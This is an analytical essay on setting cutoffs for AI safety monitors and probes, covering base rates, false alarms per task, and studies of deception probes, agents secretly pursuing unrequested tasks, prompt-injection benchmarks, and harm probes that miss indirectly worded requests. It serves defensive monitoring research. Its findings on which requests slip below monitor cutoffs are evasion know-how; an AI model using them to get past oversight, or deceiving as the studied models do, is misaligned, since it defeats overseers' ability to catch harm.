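| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 158,600 | 15.9 | 174,500 |

A monitor with a cutoff of 1.00 is worse than no monitor. Engineers set an equivalent cutoff if they train a probe on equal numbers of harmful and benign texts and then apply the default cutoff of 0.5 to the probe's output, because a well-fitted probe outputs 0.5 where the two curves cross.

Small deviations from the best cutoff add little to the total cost. An operator who chose a 1% false-alarm limit without calculating the best cutoff would end up only about 1.5% above the minimum. Improving the probe reduces the cost much more. With a d′ of 3, the best cutoff is 2.27 and the total cost is about 34,900, less than half the weaker probe's minimum.

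A monitor's best cutoff depends on what happens after the alarm, because the "cost of a miss" is how much worse it is to miss a harmful case than to catch it. If an alarm sends the case to a reviewer who stops only half of the harmful requests, catching a case is worth half as much. β then doubles, and the best cutoff for the probe with a d′ of 2 rises by about 0.35.

The cutoff should also change when the monitor moves to a new population. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, argued that many fields where this matters don't appreciate the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation, citing tests for HIV and for flaws in aircraft. Swets and colleagues later described how manufacturers had set the cutoffs of HIV blood tests for screening donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false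 positive does much less harm in screening, where it wastes a pint of good blood, than in diagnosis, where a healthy person is told that they may have HIV.

The same cutoffs also applied to groups whose infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of each error were the same for both groups, the best β would be over 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors. A company that moves a monitor from a general chatbot to a product for security researchers faces the same problem. The share of harmful requests and the harm done by refusing an honest one may both change, even if the probe works equally well in both places.

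### What an alarm means when harm is rare

With the cutoff set at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe with a d′ of 2 raises about 37 true alarms and 10,000 false ones per million requests. About 99.6% of its alarms therefore come from benign requests, even though only 1% of benign requests raise an alarm.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they confuse the two or forget how rare the harmful cases are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this idea to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping every ten records into one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

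Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the usefulness of such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Several detectors in the published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

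The two probes show the same pattern. The table shows how many alarms an operator has to check, on average, to find one harmful request when one request in 10,000 is harmful.

| False-alarm rate | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 134 |
| 0.1% | 73 | 23 |

Using the better probe at a 1% false-alarm rate halves the number of false alarms per true detection. Keeping the weaker probe and lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% cuts that number by almost three-quarters, but also reduces the detection rate from 37% to 14%. A stricter cutoff makes each alarm more credible partly by excluding the cases that are harder to detect.

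How far this argument applies to a safety monitor depends on who or what receives the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who would soon learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations and other plants. Swets and colleagues describe a similar problem in aircraft, where the US aviation authority once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because the alarms were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers. If the alarms go to a second program, checking 10,000 harmless requests per million may be practical, and the program won't start ignoring alarms because most are false.

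The cost rule may not capture this difference, because it gives every false alarm the same weight. In the example, its best cutoff produces about 360 false alarms for each true one, which is worthwhile if each false alarm is only a thousandth as bad as a miss. But if reviewers stop reading carefully after the first hundred, further false alarms also cause misses. In that case, the operator should use a stricter cutoff than the rule gives or limit the number of alarms per day.

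Axelsson also chose to count ten log records as one case. The size of a case matters for monitors too, because a longer text gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the operator specifies whether it is per token, per message or per conversation.

### When the scores aren't two equal bell curves

The Neyman–Pearson rule and the cost rule work with any two distributions, not just normal ones, as long as the operator knows the likelihood ratio. The formula for the cutoff and the detection rates calculated from d′, however, depend on the distributions' shapes. In the early years of the theory, Rudnick noted in *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background* that it led easily to practical conclusions when the noise was normal, but that other kinds of noise were harder to handle.

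Harmful requests probably vary more than in the model, ranging from blatant demands for malware to stories with a usable method hidden inside. Suppose their scores still have a mean of 2 but a standard deviation of 1.5. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.87, yet the detection rate at 0.1% false alarms rises from 14% to 23%, because more harmful requests now have very high scores. Comparing the two situations by AUROC would therefore favor the wrong one for a strict monitor.

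Unequal widths also make the curves cross twice. Far enough to the left, the wider harmful curve is above the benign one again, so a very low score is evidence of harm. Landy shows that the best rule is to raise an alarm above one cutoff and below a second, lower one. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a β of 10, the lower cutoff would be about −5.5. Practically no cases of either kind score that low, so using a single cutoff loses almost nothing. The lower cutoff would matter more if the widths differed more.

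A heavy tail of benign scores degrades the detector far more. Suppose that 1% of benign requests are hard negatives, like the question about the Equifax breach, and that their scores form a bell curve around 3, above the harmful mean of 2. The AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. But a cutoff of 3.09, which would give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% without the hard negatives, now gives 0.56%. Returning to 0.1% requires raising the cutoff to about 4.3, which reduces the detection rate from 14% to about 1%.

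In this example the likelihood ratio rises to about 31 at a score of 3.3, then falls to about 8 at a score of 5 because the hard negatives increasingly outnumber everything else. The Neyman–Pearson rule would raise an alarm only in a narrow band around 3.3, which would catch about 3% of harmful requests, nearly three times as many as the best single cutoff. But few operators would want a monitor that raises no alarm at its highest scores, and an attacker who learned about the band could try to score above it. A second score that distinguishes hard negatives from real attacks would be better.

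Swets and colleagues report that measured ROC curves are usually close to the idealised shape. Their evidence comes from fields such as medical diagnosis, and it would be risky to assume the same for the far left of a probe's curve, where a few unusual benign texts can determine the result. An operator can count how many real benign texts score above each cutoff instead of assuming a shape for the distribution of benign scores. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires harmful texts that resemble those the monitor will be used on.

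### Costs that nobody can state

The formula also needs a ratio of costs. It is hard to say how many refused nurses and network engineers are as bad as one answered request for help with a weapon, and the answer matters a great deal. For the probe with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best cutoffs are:

| False alarms as costly as one miss | Best cutoff | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
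|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% |

Reasonable people could hold any of these views about a serious harm. An error in the base rate has the same effect as an error in the costs, because β depends only on their product. If one request in 100,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000, someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should use the cutoff in the top row.

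Some operators state how they weight misses against false alarms, as Google did for its Gemini probes. Others choose a false-alarm limit, which implies weights they can find by solving the formula for them. A 0.1% limit puts the cutoff at 3.09, where the likelihood ratio of the probe with a d′ of 2 is about 65. With 9,999 benign requests for every harmful one, that cutoff is the best choice only if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. A 1% limit implies that a miss is about 700 times as bad.

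This calculation also needs a base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a claim, use signal-detection theory to argue that setting such a threshold requires information about base rates as well as values. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the same 0.1% limit would imply that a miss is about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator should raise the cutoff if that ratio seems too high and lower it if it seems too low.

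## How much does a well-ranking probe catch at a strict cutoff?

In the bell-curve model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 catches only 37% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Researchers have to test a real probe at a strict cutoff to find out what it catches there, and many don't. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, compares ways of detecting a model's lies by their AUROC and by their detection rate at the default cutoff of 0.5, and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. Results from tests at strict cutoffs vary widely, and some probes catch almost nothing.

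### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes for high-stakes conversations on six datasets that differed from the synthetic training data. The mean AUROC was about 0.92, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor detected 55%, using more than a million times as much computation as the probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues identify this monitor in an online summary as Llama-3.3-70B with a prompt asking about the stakes.

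The 43% is an average across datasets, and detection was low on all of them except one of medical transcripts. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone if false alarms directly affected users. If an alarm only triggers a further check, they consider a false-alarm rate of 20–40% reasonable, and their probes catch far more at those rates.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the score of any of the language models. McKenzie and colleagues didn't report how this changed detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the scores for each class followed bell curves of equal width, detection would rise from about 33% to 45% with 32 examples and to 63% with 256.

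Another way to measure the problem is to fix the detection rate and count the false alarms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) does this for probes that detect when a model calls a software tool incorrectly. At a cutoff that caught 90% of the errors, the false-alarm rate was about 34% on models with 70 billion parameters and 50–60% on models with about 8 billion. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a cutoff meant to catch 80% of attacks raised 12 false alarms for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

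A small difference in AUROC can also correspond to a larger difference at a strict cutoff. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. They used the probes to detect when AI agents were secretly working on a task the user hadn't requested. After each action an agent took, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

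The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the text of the agent's actions. If each monitor's scores for positive and negative cases followed normal distributions with equal spread, this 0.01 difference would mean that the probe caught 79% of positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the text monitor caught 69%.

### Four tests with cutoffs fixed in advance

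In these comparisons, researchers often read the detection rate off the ROC curve of the test data. An operator can't, because they have to set the cutoff before the cases arrive. Gao therefore set each cutoff on separate data and kept it fixed for the test.

Gao's study tests monitors in four settings. In the first, they identify high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' data. In the second, they predict, before a small Llama model has written anything, whether it will refuse a request. The third uses AgentDojo, a test environment in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an AI agent receives from its tools, and the monitors predict whether the agent will follow them. The fourth uses ST-WebAgentBench, where the monitors predict whether a web-browsing agent will fail at its task.

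In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only the visible text, one that uses only activations, and a joint monitor that uses both. For each of two false-alarm budgets, 5% and 10%, Gao looked for a cutoff that would keep false alarms within the budget with 95% confidence. The table shows the detection rates on the test data, with the actual false-alarm rates in brackets.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
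|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
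| | Joint | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| Web agent | Text | 0.850 | no cutoff | no cutoff |
| | Activations | 0.874 | no cutoff | no cutoff |
| | Joint | 0.871 | no cutoff | no cutoff |

Gao decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of cases at both budgets, and none of the monitors did. Gao chose the 80% figure, however, and some operators would accept less.

The joint monitor for high-stakes inputs detected 64% of cases at the 5% false-alarm budget, but its actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%. The cutoff for the 10% budget produced 2.3% false alarms and detected 74% of cases, so a cutoff that produced 5% false alarms would have detected at least that many of the same test cases. Much of the shortfall in this setting comes from the safety margin, which was wide because Gao had only 69 benign inputs for setting the cutoff.

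Gao may also have tested an easy version of the task. Gao groups the inputs by medical specialty, so they seem to come from the medical transcripts, the only dataset on which McKenzie and colleagues' probes did well at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The safety margin matters less for refusals. Without it, the activation monitor would have detected 75% at the 5% budget instead of 72%, so most of the misses happen because the scores of refused and answered requests overlap. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. When Gao removed them, the joint monitor still detected 71% and 77% at the two budgets.

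These two settings also provide good evidence for using activations. At the 5% budget, adding activations to the text raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). It also halved the false-alarm rate for refusals. At the 10% budget, the gains were 8 points for high-stakes inputs, which could be due to chance, and 4 points for refusals.

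The gains are more impressive when the text monitor is stronger. For high-stakes inputs, the monitor used only the words in the text, so a language model reading the same text might have eliminated the gain. For refusals, the monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, which makes the smaller gain there more convincing. Gao had seen results on both benchmarks before running these tests, so the tests are less independent than the two agent tests.

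### Almost no detections on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, Gao ran the agent ten times on each case, because the agent may obey the attacker on one attempt and not on the next. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe attempt. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

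At the 5% budget, the text and activation monitors each detected 2 of the 38 unsafe cases, and the joint monitor detected 1. Another monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the highest AUROC in this setting (0.92) but detected none.

The AUROC of 0.92 and the detection rate of zero measure different things. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases and uses a cutoff based on the highest score among a case's safe attempts. The other monitors' AUROCs, which compare whole cases, are only about 0.80. Catching 0 of 38 cases is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. It is still a very poor result for a monitor whose AUROC alone would look excellent.

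At the 10% false-alarm budget, the three main monitors detected more than half of the unsafe cases, but their false-alarm rates were 19–20%, about twice the budget. Gao calculated that if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the cutoff, the activation monitor would have had only a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms. The two sets must therefore have differed in a way that affected the scores.

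At the 5% budget, every detection came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from those tasks, giving it a false-alarm rate of 14% on them and 2.7% overall.

Adding activations to the text didn't help on AgentDojo at either budget, though the test had only 38 unsafe cases and Gao had set a minimum of 40 for a firm conclusion. The shortage was worse in the web-agent setting, where Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the cutoff, too few to certify one even for the 10% budget. The test set there was also one benign case short of its minimum. Without a cutoff, the monitor raises no alarms, so its false-alarm rate of zero isn't evidence that it works.

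### False alarms per reading and per task

Gao's results on AgentDojo depend heavily on counting false alarms by case. Repeated readings add up in the same way as the tokens of a long text. If each reading of a harmless task has probability p of raising one and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An operator who sets the cutoff at a 5% false-alarm rate per reading could interrupt 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. If false alarms are independent across readings, the chance of at least one is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

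Readings from the same task usually aren't independent, because they share a user, a topic and much of their text. If a monitor raises a false alarm on a fraction p of readings and takes n readings per task, then without independence we can only say that the fraction of tasks with at least one false alarm lies between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). Suppose a monitor takes ten readings in each of 1,000 harmless tasks and raises a false alarm on 500 of the 10,000 readings. Those false alarms could fall in as few as 50 tasks or as many as 500, so the rate per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

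| Where the 500 false alarms occur | Tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| On all ten readings of the same 50 tasks | 50 (5%) |
| Independently of each other | about 401 (40%) |
| On one reading in each of 500 tasks | 500 (50%) |

The false-alarm rate per reading is 5% in every row, so an engineer who pools all the readings can't tell which row applies. Collecting a million more readings would only make the estimate of that 5% more precise. To tell which row applies, the engineer needs to know which readings belong to the same task.

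The solution is to group the scores by task. A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the cutoff, so the engineer can take the highest score from each harmless task and choose a cutoff that only 5% of those scores exceed. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set cutoffs this way for monitors that check a model's output step by step. They counted a false alarm when any step of a safe answer or conversation crossed the cutoff, and their false-alarm rates stayed within the chosen limits on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. Their scores came mostly from separate models instead of activation probes, but the method is the same for any score.

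Limiting false positives per task rather than per reading requires a stricter cutoff. If a task has ten independent readings, a 5% false-positive rate per task requires a rate of about 0.5% per reading. For the probe with a d′ of 2, this reduces the chance of catching a harmful reading from 64% to 28%. The monitor would still catch over 95% of harmful tasks if all ten readings in each were harmful, so the stricter cutoff mainly reduces detection of tasks with a single harmful reading.

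The number of readings can matter more than the choice of monitor. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each AgentDojo case and set a new cutoff for the 5% budget, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases. With ten attempts, it detected 2 of 38. The samples are small, and Gao made the comparison after seeing the main results. Still, the ten-attempt figure isn't a reliable guide for an agent that never retries a task.

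### Deception probes

Much of the interest in probes comes from the hope that they can detect when a model is lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, far better than most of the results above. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* (2026), they could reproduce this figure only by copying what looked like a mistake in the published code.

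The probe scores each answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the cutoff should be the average that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73%.

The probe lost almost a quarter of its detections when the researchers corrected how they set the cutoff, even though its scores stayed the same. This is slightly surprising because averages usually vary less than single tokens, so a cutoff based on tokens should be too high and miss more lies. One possible explanation is that some short answers had high averages. A three-token answer counts as one answer in a hundred when the engineer compares answers, but as only three tokens among many thousands in the pool, so it could raise a cutoff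 based on answers much more.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on models they had trained to hide something. One of them behaves as if it knows the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers trained new probes for each model and set the cutoff so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests would raise an alarm. The median AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 for models that had only been told to lie. The median balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that raise no alarm, was 0.52, compared with 0.85.

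A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the detection rate was only four percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.75, the best possible cutoff would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The probe could therefore still partly distinguish lies from honest answers, but hardly at all at the cutoff the researchers had chosen.

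*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims by agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. The probe's AUROC was 0.979.

| False-alarm rate per turn | Deceptive tasks detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

A small change in the cutoff thus takes the probe from missing most deceptive tasks to catching all of them. However, the table counts detections per task but false alarms per turn, and tasks in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 16-turn honest task would have a 15% chance of raising at least one false alarm at the strictest of these cutoffs and a 56% chance at the loosest. The perfect detection rate in the last row might therefore come with false alarms on about half of all honest tasks.

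Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts from Google's Gemini models, which made the false claims, through a smaller open model and probed the smaller model's activations. The results therefore show how well a probe can recognise deception in a transcript. A probe on the deceiving model itself could do better or worse.

### Training for the low-false-alarm region

If an operator only cares about false-alarm rates below 10%, training a probe to rank cases well at higher rates seems wasteful. The area under the ROC curve between two false-alarm rates is called the partial AUROC. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) describes ways to train a classifier to maximise it, and gives biometric screening as an example where false alarms are intolerable. Maximising the partial area is harder than maximising the full area, because only the highest-scoring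 benign cases count, and these change as the classifier learns.

Gao tried this on the refusal data, training the activation monitor for false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

| | Original training | Training for 0–10% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.918 |
| Detection rate at the 10% budget | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 8.7% | 6.7% |

The new monitor detects more refusals and raises fewer false alarms, but has a lower AUROC. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would pick the worse monitor for this budget.

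A probe can catch more at a strict cutoff without having a higher AUROC, because false-alarm rates from 0 to 10% make up only a tenth of the width of the ROC curve. Raising the detection rate by three percentage points throughout that range adds just 0.003 to the AUROC. Slightly lower detection rates across the other nine-tenths can easily cancel that gain, even though an operator who allows a false-alarm rate of at most 10% would never use that part of the curve.

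One result is too little evidence to recommend this kind of training. Gao tried it after seeing the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. In a separate version for the 5% budget, which Gao specified before testing, detection fell from 72% to 57%. Gao doesn't explain the drop, but a narrower range leaves fewer benign examples to learn from, so the monitor may have overfit to a few high-scoring training examples.

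## Which harmful requests score below the cutoff?

A detection rate counts every harmful case equally. The probes for high-stakes conversations caught 43% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, but how useful that is depends on which 57% they missed.

Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported in 1978 that a test's accuracy can vary with the severity of the disease, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. In *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) explain that many tuberculosis tests have a cutoff and detect only people whose airways contain more than a certain amount of bacteria. In one worked example, a tongue-swab test catches 68% of cases among people who seek care for symptoms but only 33% in the general population, because people with milder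 symptoms tend to carry fewer bacteria.

The most important division for a safety monitor is between harmful requests the model would refuse anyway and those it would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured detection separately for each group and found that the monitors did much worse on the requests the model answers.

### One request in three wordings

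Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a language model rewrite each one at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. All three ask for the same thing, which two language models checked for every request. Two people also checked a sample of 100 and judged the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of them.

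Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if any of the eight replies gave harmful help. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Four of the seven monitors were text guards, language models that classify a request as safe or unsafe from its text. The other three used Gemma's activations. A linear probe used those at the last token of the request, while an "attention" probe learned how much weight to give each token. The third, Latent Guard, compared a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's cutoff to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real conversations, and kept it the same for all three wordings.

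These are the results for the indirect requests:

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate, refused requests | Detection rate, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The three monitors caught about two-thirds of the requests that the model refused, but less than a quarter of those it answered, which are the ones that need a monitor. The text guards varied more. The weakest, Llama Guard 3, caught 26% of refused requests and 4% of answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard, a much larger model from OpenAI, caught 63% and 55%.

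### Two groups of harmful requests on one scale

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identified a direction in a model's activations that tracks how harmful a request is, separate from the direction that tracks refusal. Karne measured how far each request lay along the first direction, in standard deviations of the benign prompts.

| Wording | Answered requests, mean | Refused requests, mean |
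|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Direct | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| Blunt | +1.5 | +4.9 |

A cutoff of +2.1 gives a 1% false-alarm rate and lies between the two groups at every level. The standard signal-detection model uses a single bell curve for the scores of harmful requests, but two curves would fit better here, one centred above the cutoff and one below.

The AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over both groups. Karne's confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.9 for the refused indirect requests and 1.4 for the answered ones. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.92 for the refused requests and 0.76 for the answered ones. Weighting these by group size gives 0.84, close to the 0.83 Karne measured for Latent Guard, which is based on the same direction.

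A harmful request can score lower in softer wording, even when the user is asking for the same thing. The model refused 344 requests in their blunt wording but answered them in a softer one, and their harm scores fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the two versions. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344. These results help to rule out the possibility that the answered requests score lower only because they are milder.

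A feature that researchers label "harm" may largely measure how openly a request states its aim. In most training data, harmful examples tend to look harmful, so a probe can fit the data without separating the two. *False Sense of Security* (2025) likewise found that probes for malicious inputs mainly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words.

Karne also tested this by changing the activations of one of the text guards, Qwen3Guard. Karne took the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests and added it to the activations on the indirect ones, leaving their text unchanged. The share of answered requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size left it at 26%. When Karne calculated the difference from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests, the guard still flagged 96%. This is good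 evidence that explicitness alone can trigger the guard, although Karne didn't try the experiment on a probe.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, think explicitness explains only some of the misses. Across 15 models, they looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that measures only the request should rank these requests in the same order whichever model it comes from. Scores from the end of the request ranked them in nearly the same order across models, and probes there did no better than a text-only classifier.

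Scores from the last token before the reply instead followed each model's decision about whether to answer. With the cutoff set so that Latent Guard flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, it caught 44% of harmful requests at this position and 23% at the end of the request, while the models refused 32%. The later position is therefore better for detection, but a monitor there tends to miss harmful requests that the model answers, because its scores partly reflect the model's decision to answer.

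### What a lower cutoff recovers

The answered requests average +1.2, below the cutoff of +2.1, so the obvious remedy is to lower the cutoff. The table shows how doing so affects the results for indirect requests. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests that changed from refused to answered got past the linear probe.

| False-alarm rate | Refused, above cutoff on harm reading | Answered, above cutoff on harm reading | Missed by linear probe, of 344 |
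|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41% | 8% | 338 |
| 1% | 66% | 24% | 270 |
| 10% | 86% | 50% | 107 |

Even at a 10% false-alarm rate, half of the indirect requests that the model answers score below the cutoff on the harm reading. The table also shows that with a stricter cutoff, more of the harmful requests a monitor catches are ones the model refuses anyway. These make up about 82% of the harmful requests above the cutoff at the 0.1% rate, compared with 61% at the 10% rate.

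Lowering the cutoff cut the linear probe's misses by 60% and the attention probe's from 259 to 93. Karne is right that this doesn't close the gap, since every monitor still catches a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones, but an operator should care more about the number of misses than about the ratio between those shares. If alarms only escalate requests, ten times as many false alarms may be acceptable.

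The share of harmless requests blocked is probably higher than 10% on sensitive subjects, because most of the benign prompts weren't about anything dangerous. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes with cutoffs that caught 94–100% of harmful requests. Those probes also blocked 69–99% of harmless requests on the same topics.

### Adding a second monitor

Another remedy is to run two monitors and raise an alarm if either one does. As with two features, this helps less if both tend to miss the same cases. Kendall and colleagues report that in tuberculosis surveys, 42% of people with the disease had symptoms and 41% had a positive sputum smear. If the two were independent, 66% of people with the disease would have at least one. The actual figure is 61%, because the two often occur in the same people.

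Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the same 344 requests. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153. Adding WildGuard, another text guard, with both at their usual cutoffs, reduced the misses to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed only 116.

When Karne made both cutoffs stricter to keep the pair's false-alarm rate at 1%, the pair missed 163 harmful requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. No other pair did better under this rule, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

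Karne's explanation, that the monitors have the same blind spot, accounts for only part of the problem. Of the 21 pairs, 15 did miss requests together more often than chance would predict. But even if the best pair's misses had been unrelated, it would still have missed about 149 requests, compared with 153 for one monitor. Most of the benefit of a second monitor disappears because the two have to share a limit on false alarms. Averaging the two monitors' scores before applying a cutoff worked better for this pair, with 133 misses, but no other pair beat the best single monitor by averaging.

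### Retraining on every wording

Retraining can improve a monitor's ROC curve, whereas lowering the cutoff only moves the monitor along the same curve. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The model answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the cutoff to flag 1% of the 10,000 benign prompts.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with an alarming word flagged |
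|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The guard in the second row caught nearly everything, but it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, which caused false alarms. Adding indirect harmless prompts to the training data removed most of them. The retrained guards still often flagged innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process. In the last version, Karne roughly halved these remaining false alarms by including harmless requests with alarming words and penalising the guard for changing its output on harmless prompts.

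These false alarms are a drawback, but lowering the original guard's cutoff is worse. At a 10% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, the original guard caught 68% of answered requests and flagged 11% of the harmless prompts with an alarming word. The last retrained version, with a cutoff ten times stricter, caught 88% and flagged 4.8%. Its average detection rate on 24 test sets not used in its training was 52%, compared with 44% for the original.

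How many harmful requests the guard catches depends heavily on the harmless examples used to train it. In another version, Karne trained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording and added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. This version caught only 4% of answered requests. Most of the added prompts were indirect, so the guard seems to have learned that indirect requests about sensitive subjects are safe.

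Karne didn't retrain any of the monitors that read activations, but Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence on what retraining might do. They trained probes on up to 2,000 varied examples each of harmful and harmless requests. With the full set, a linear probe at the end of the request ranked harmful requests in persuasive language almost as well as the plain originals. But when its false-alarm rate matched that of the models' own refusals, it caught only 31.5% of all harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. Whether Karne's method would help a probe more is an open question.

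### Counting the alarms that change something

If the model answers a share a of the harmful requests in a test set, then the usual detection rate is

detection rate = a × (rate on answered requests) + (1 − a) × (rate on refused requests)

Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so a was about 0.09. A monitor that caught 95% of the refused requests and none of the answered ones would detect 86% of the requests in this test set but prevent no harmful answers. The low share reflects the wording of the test sets, since Karne's rewriting model classed 335 of the originals as blunt, 298 as direct and only 14 as indirect.

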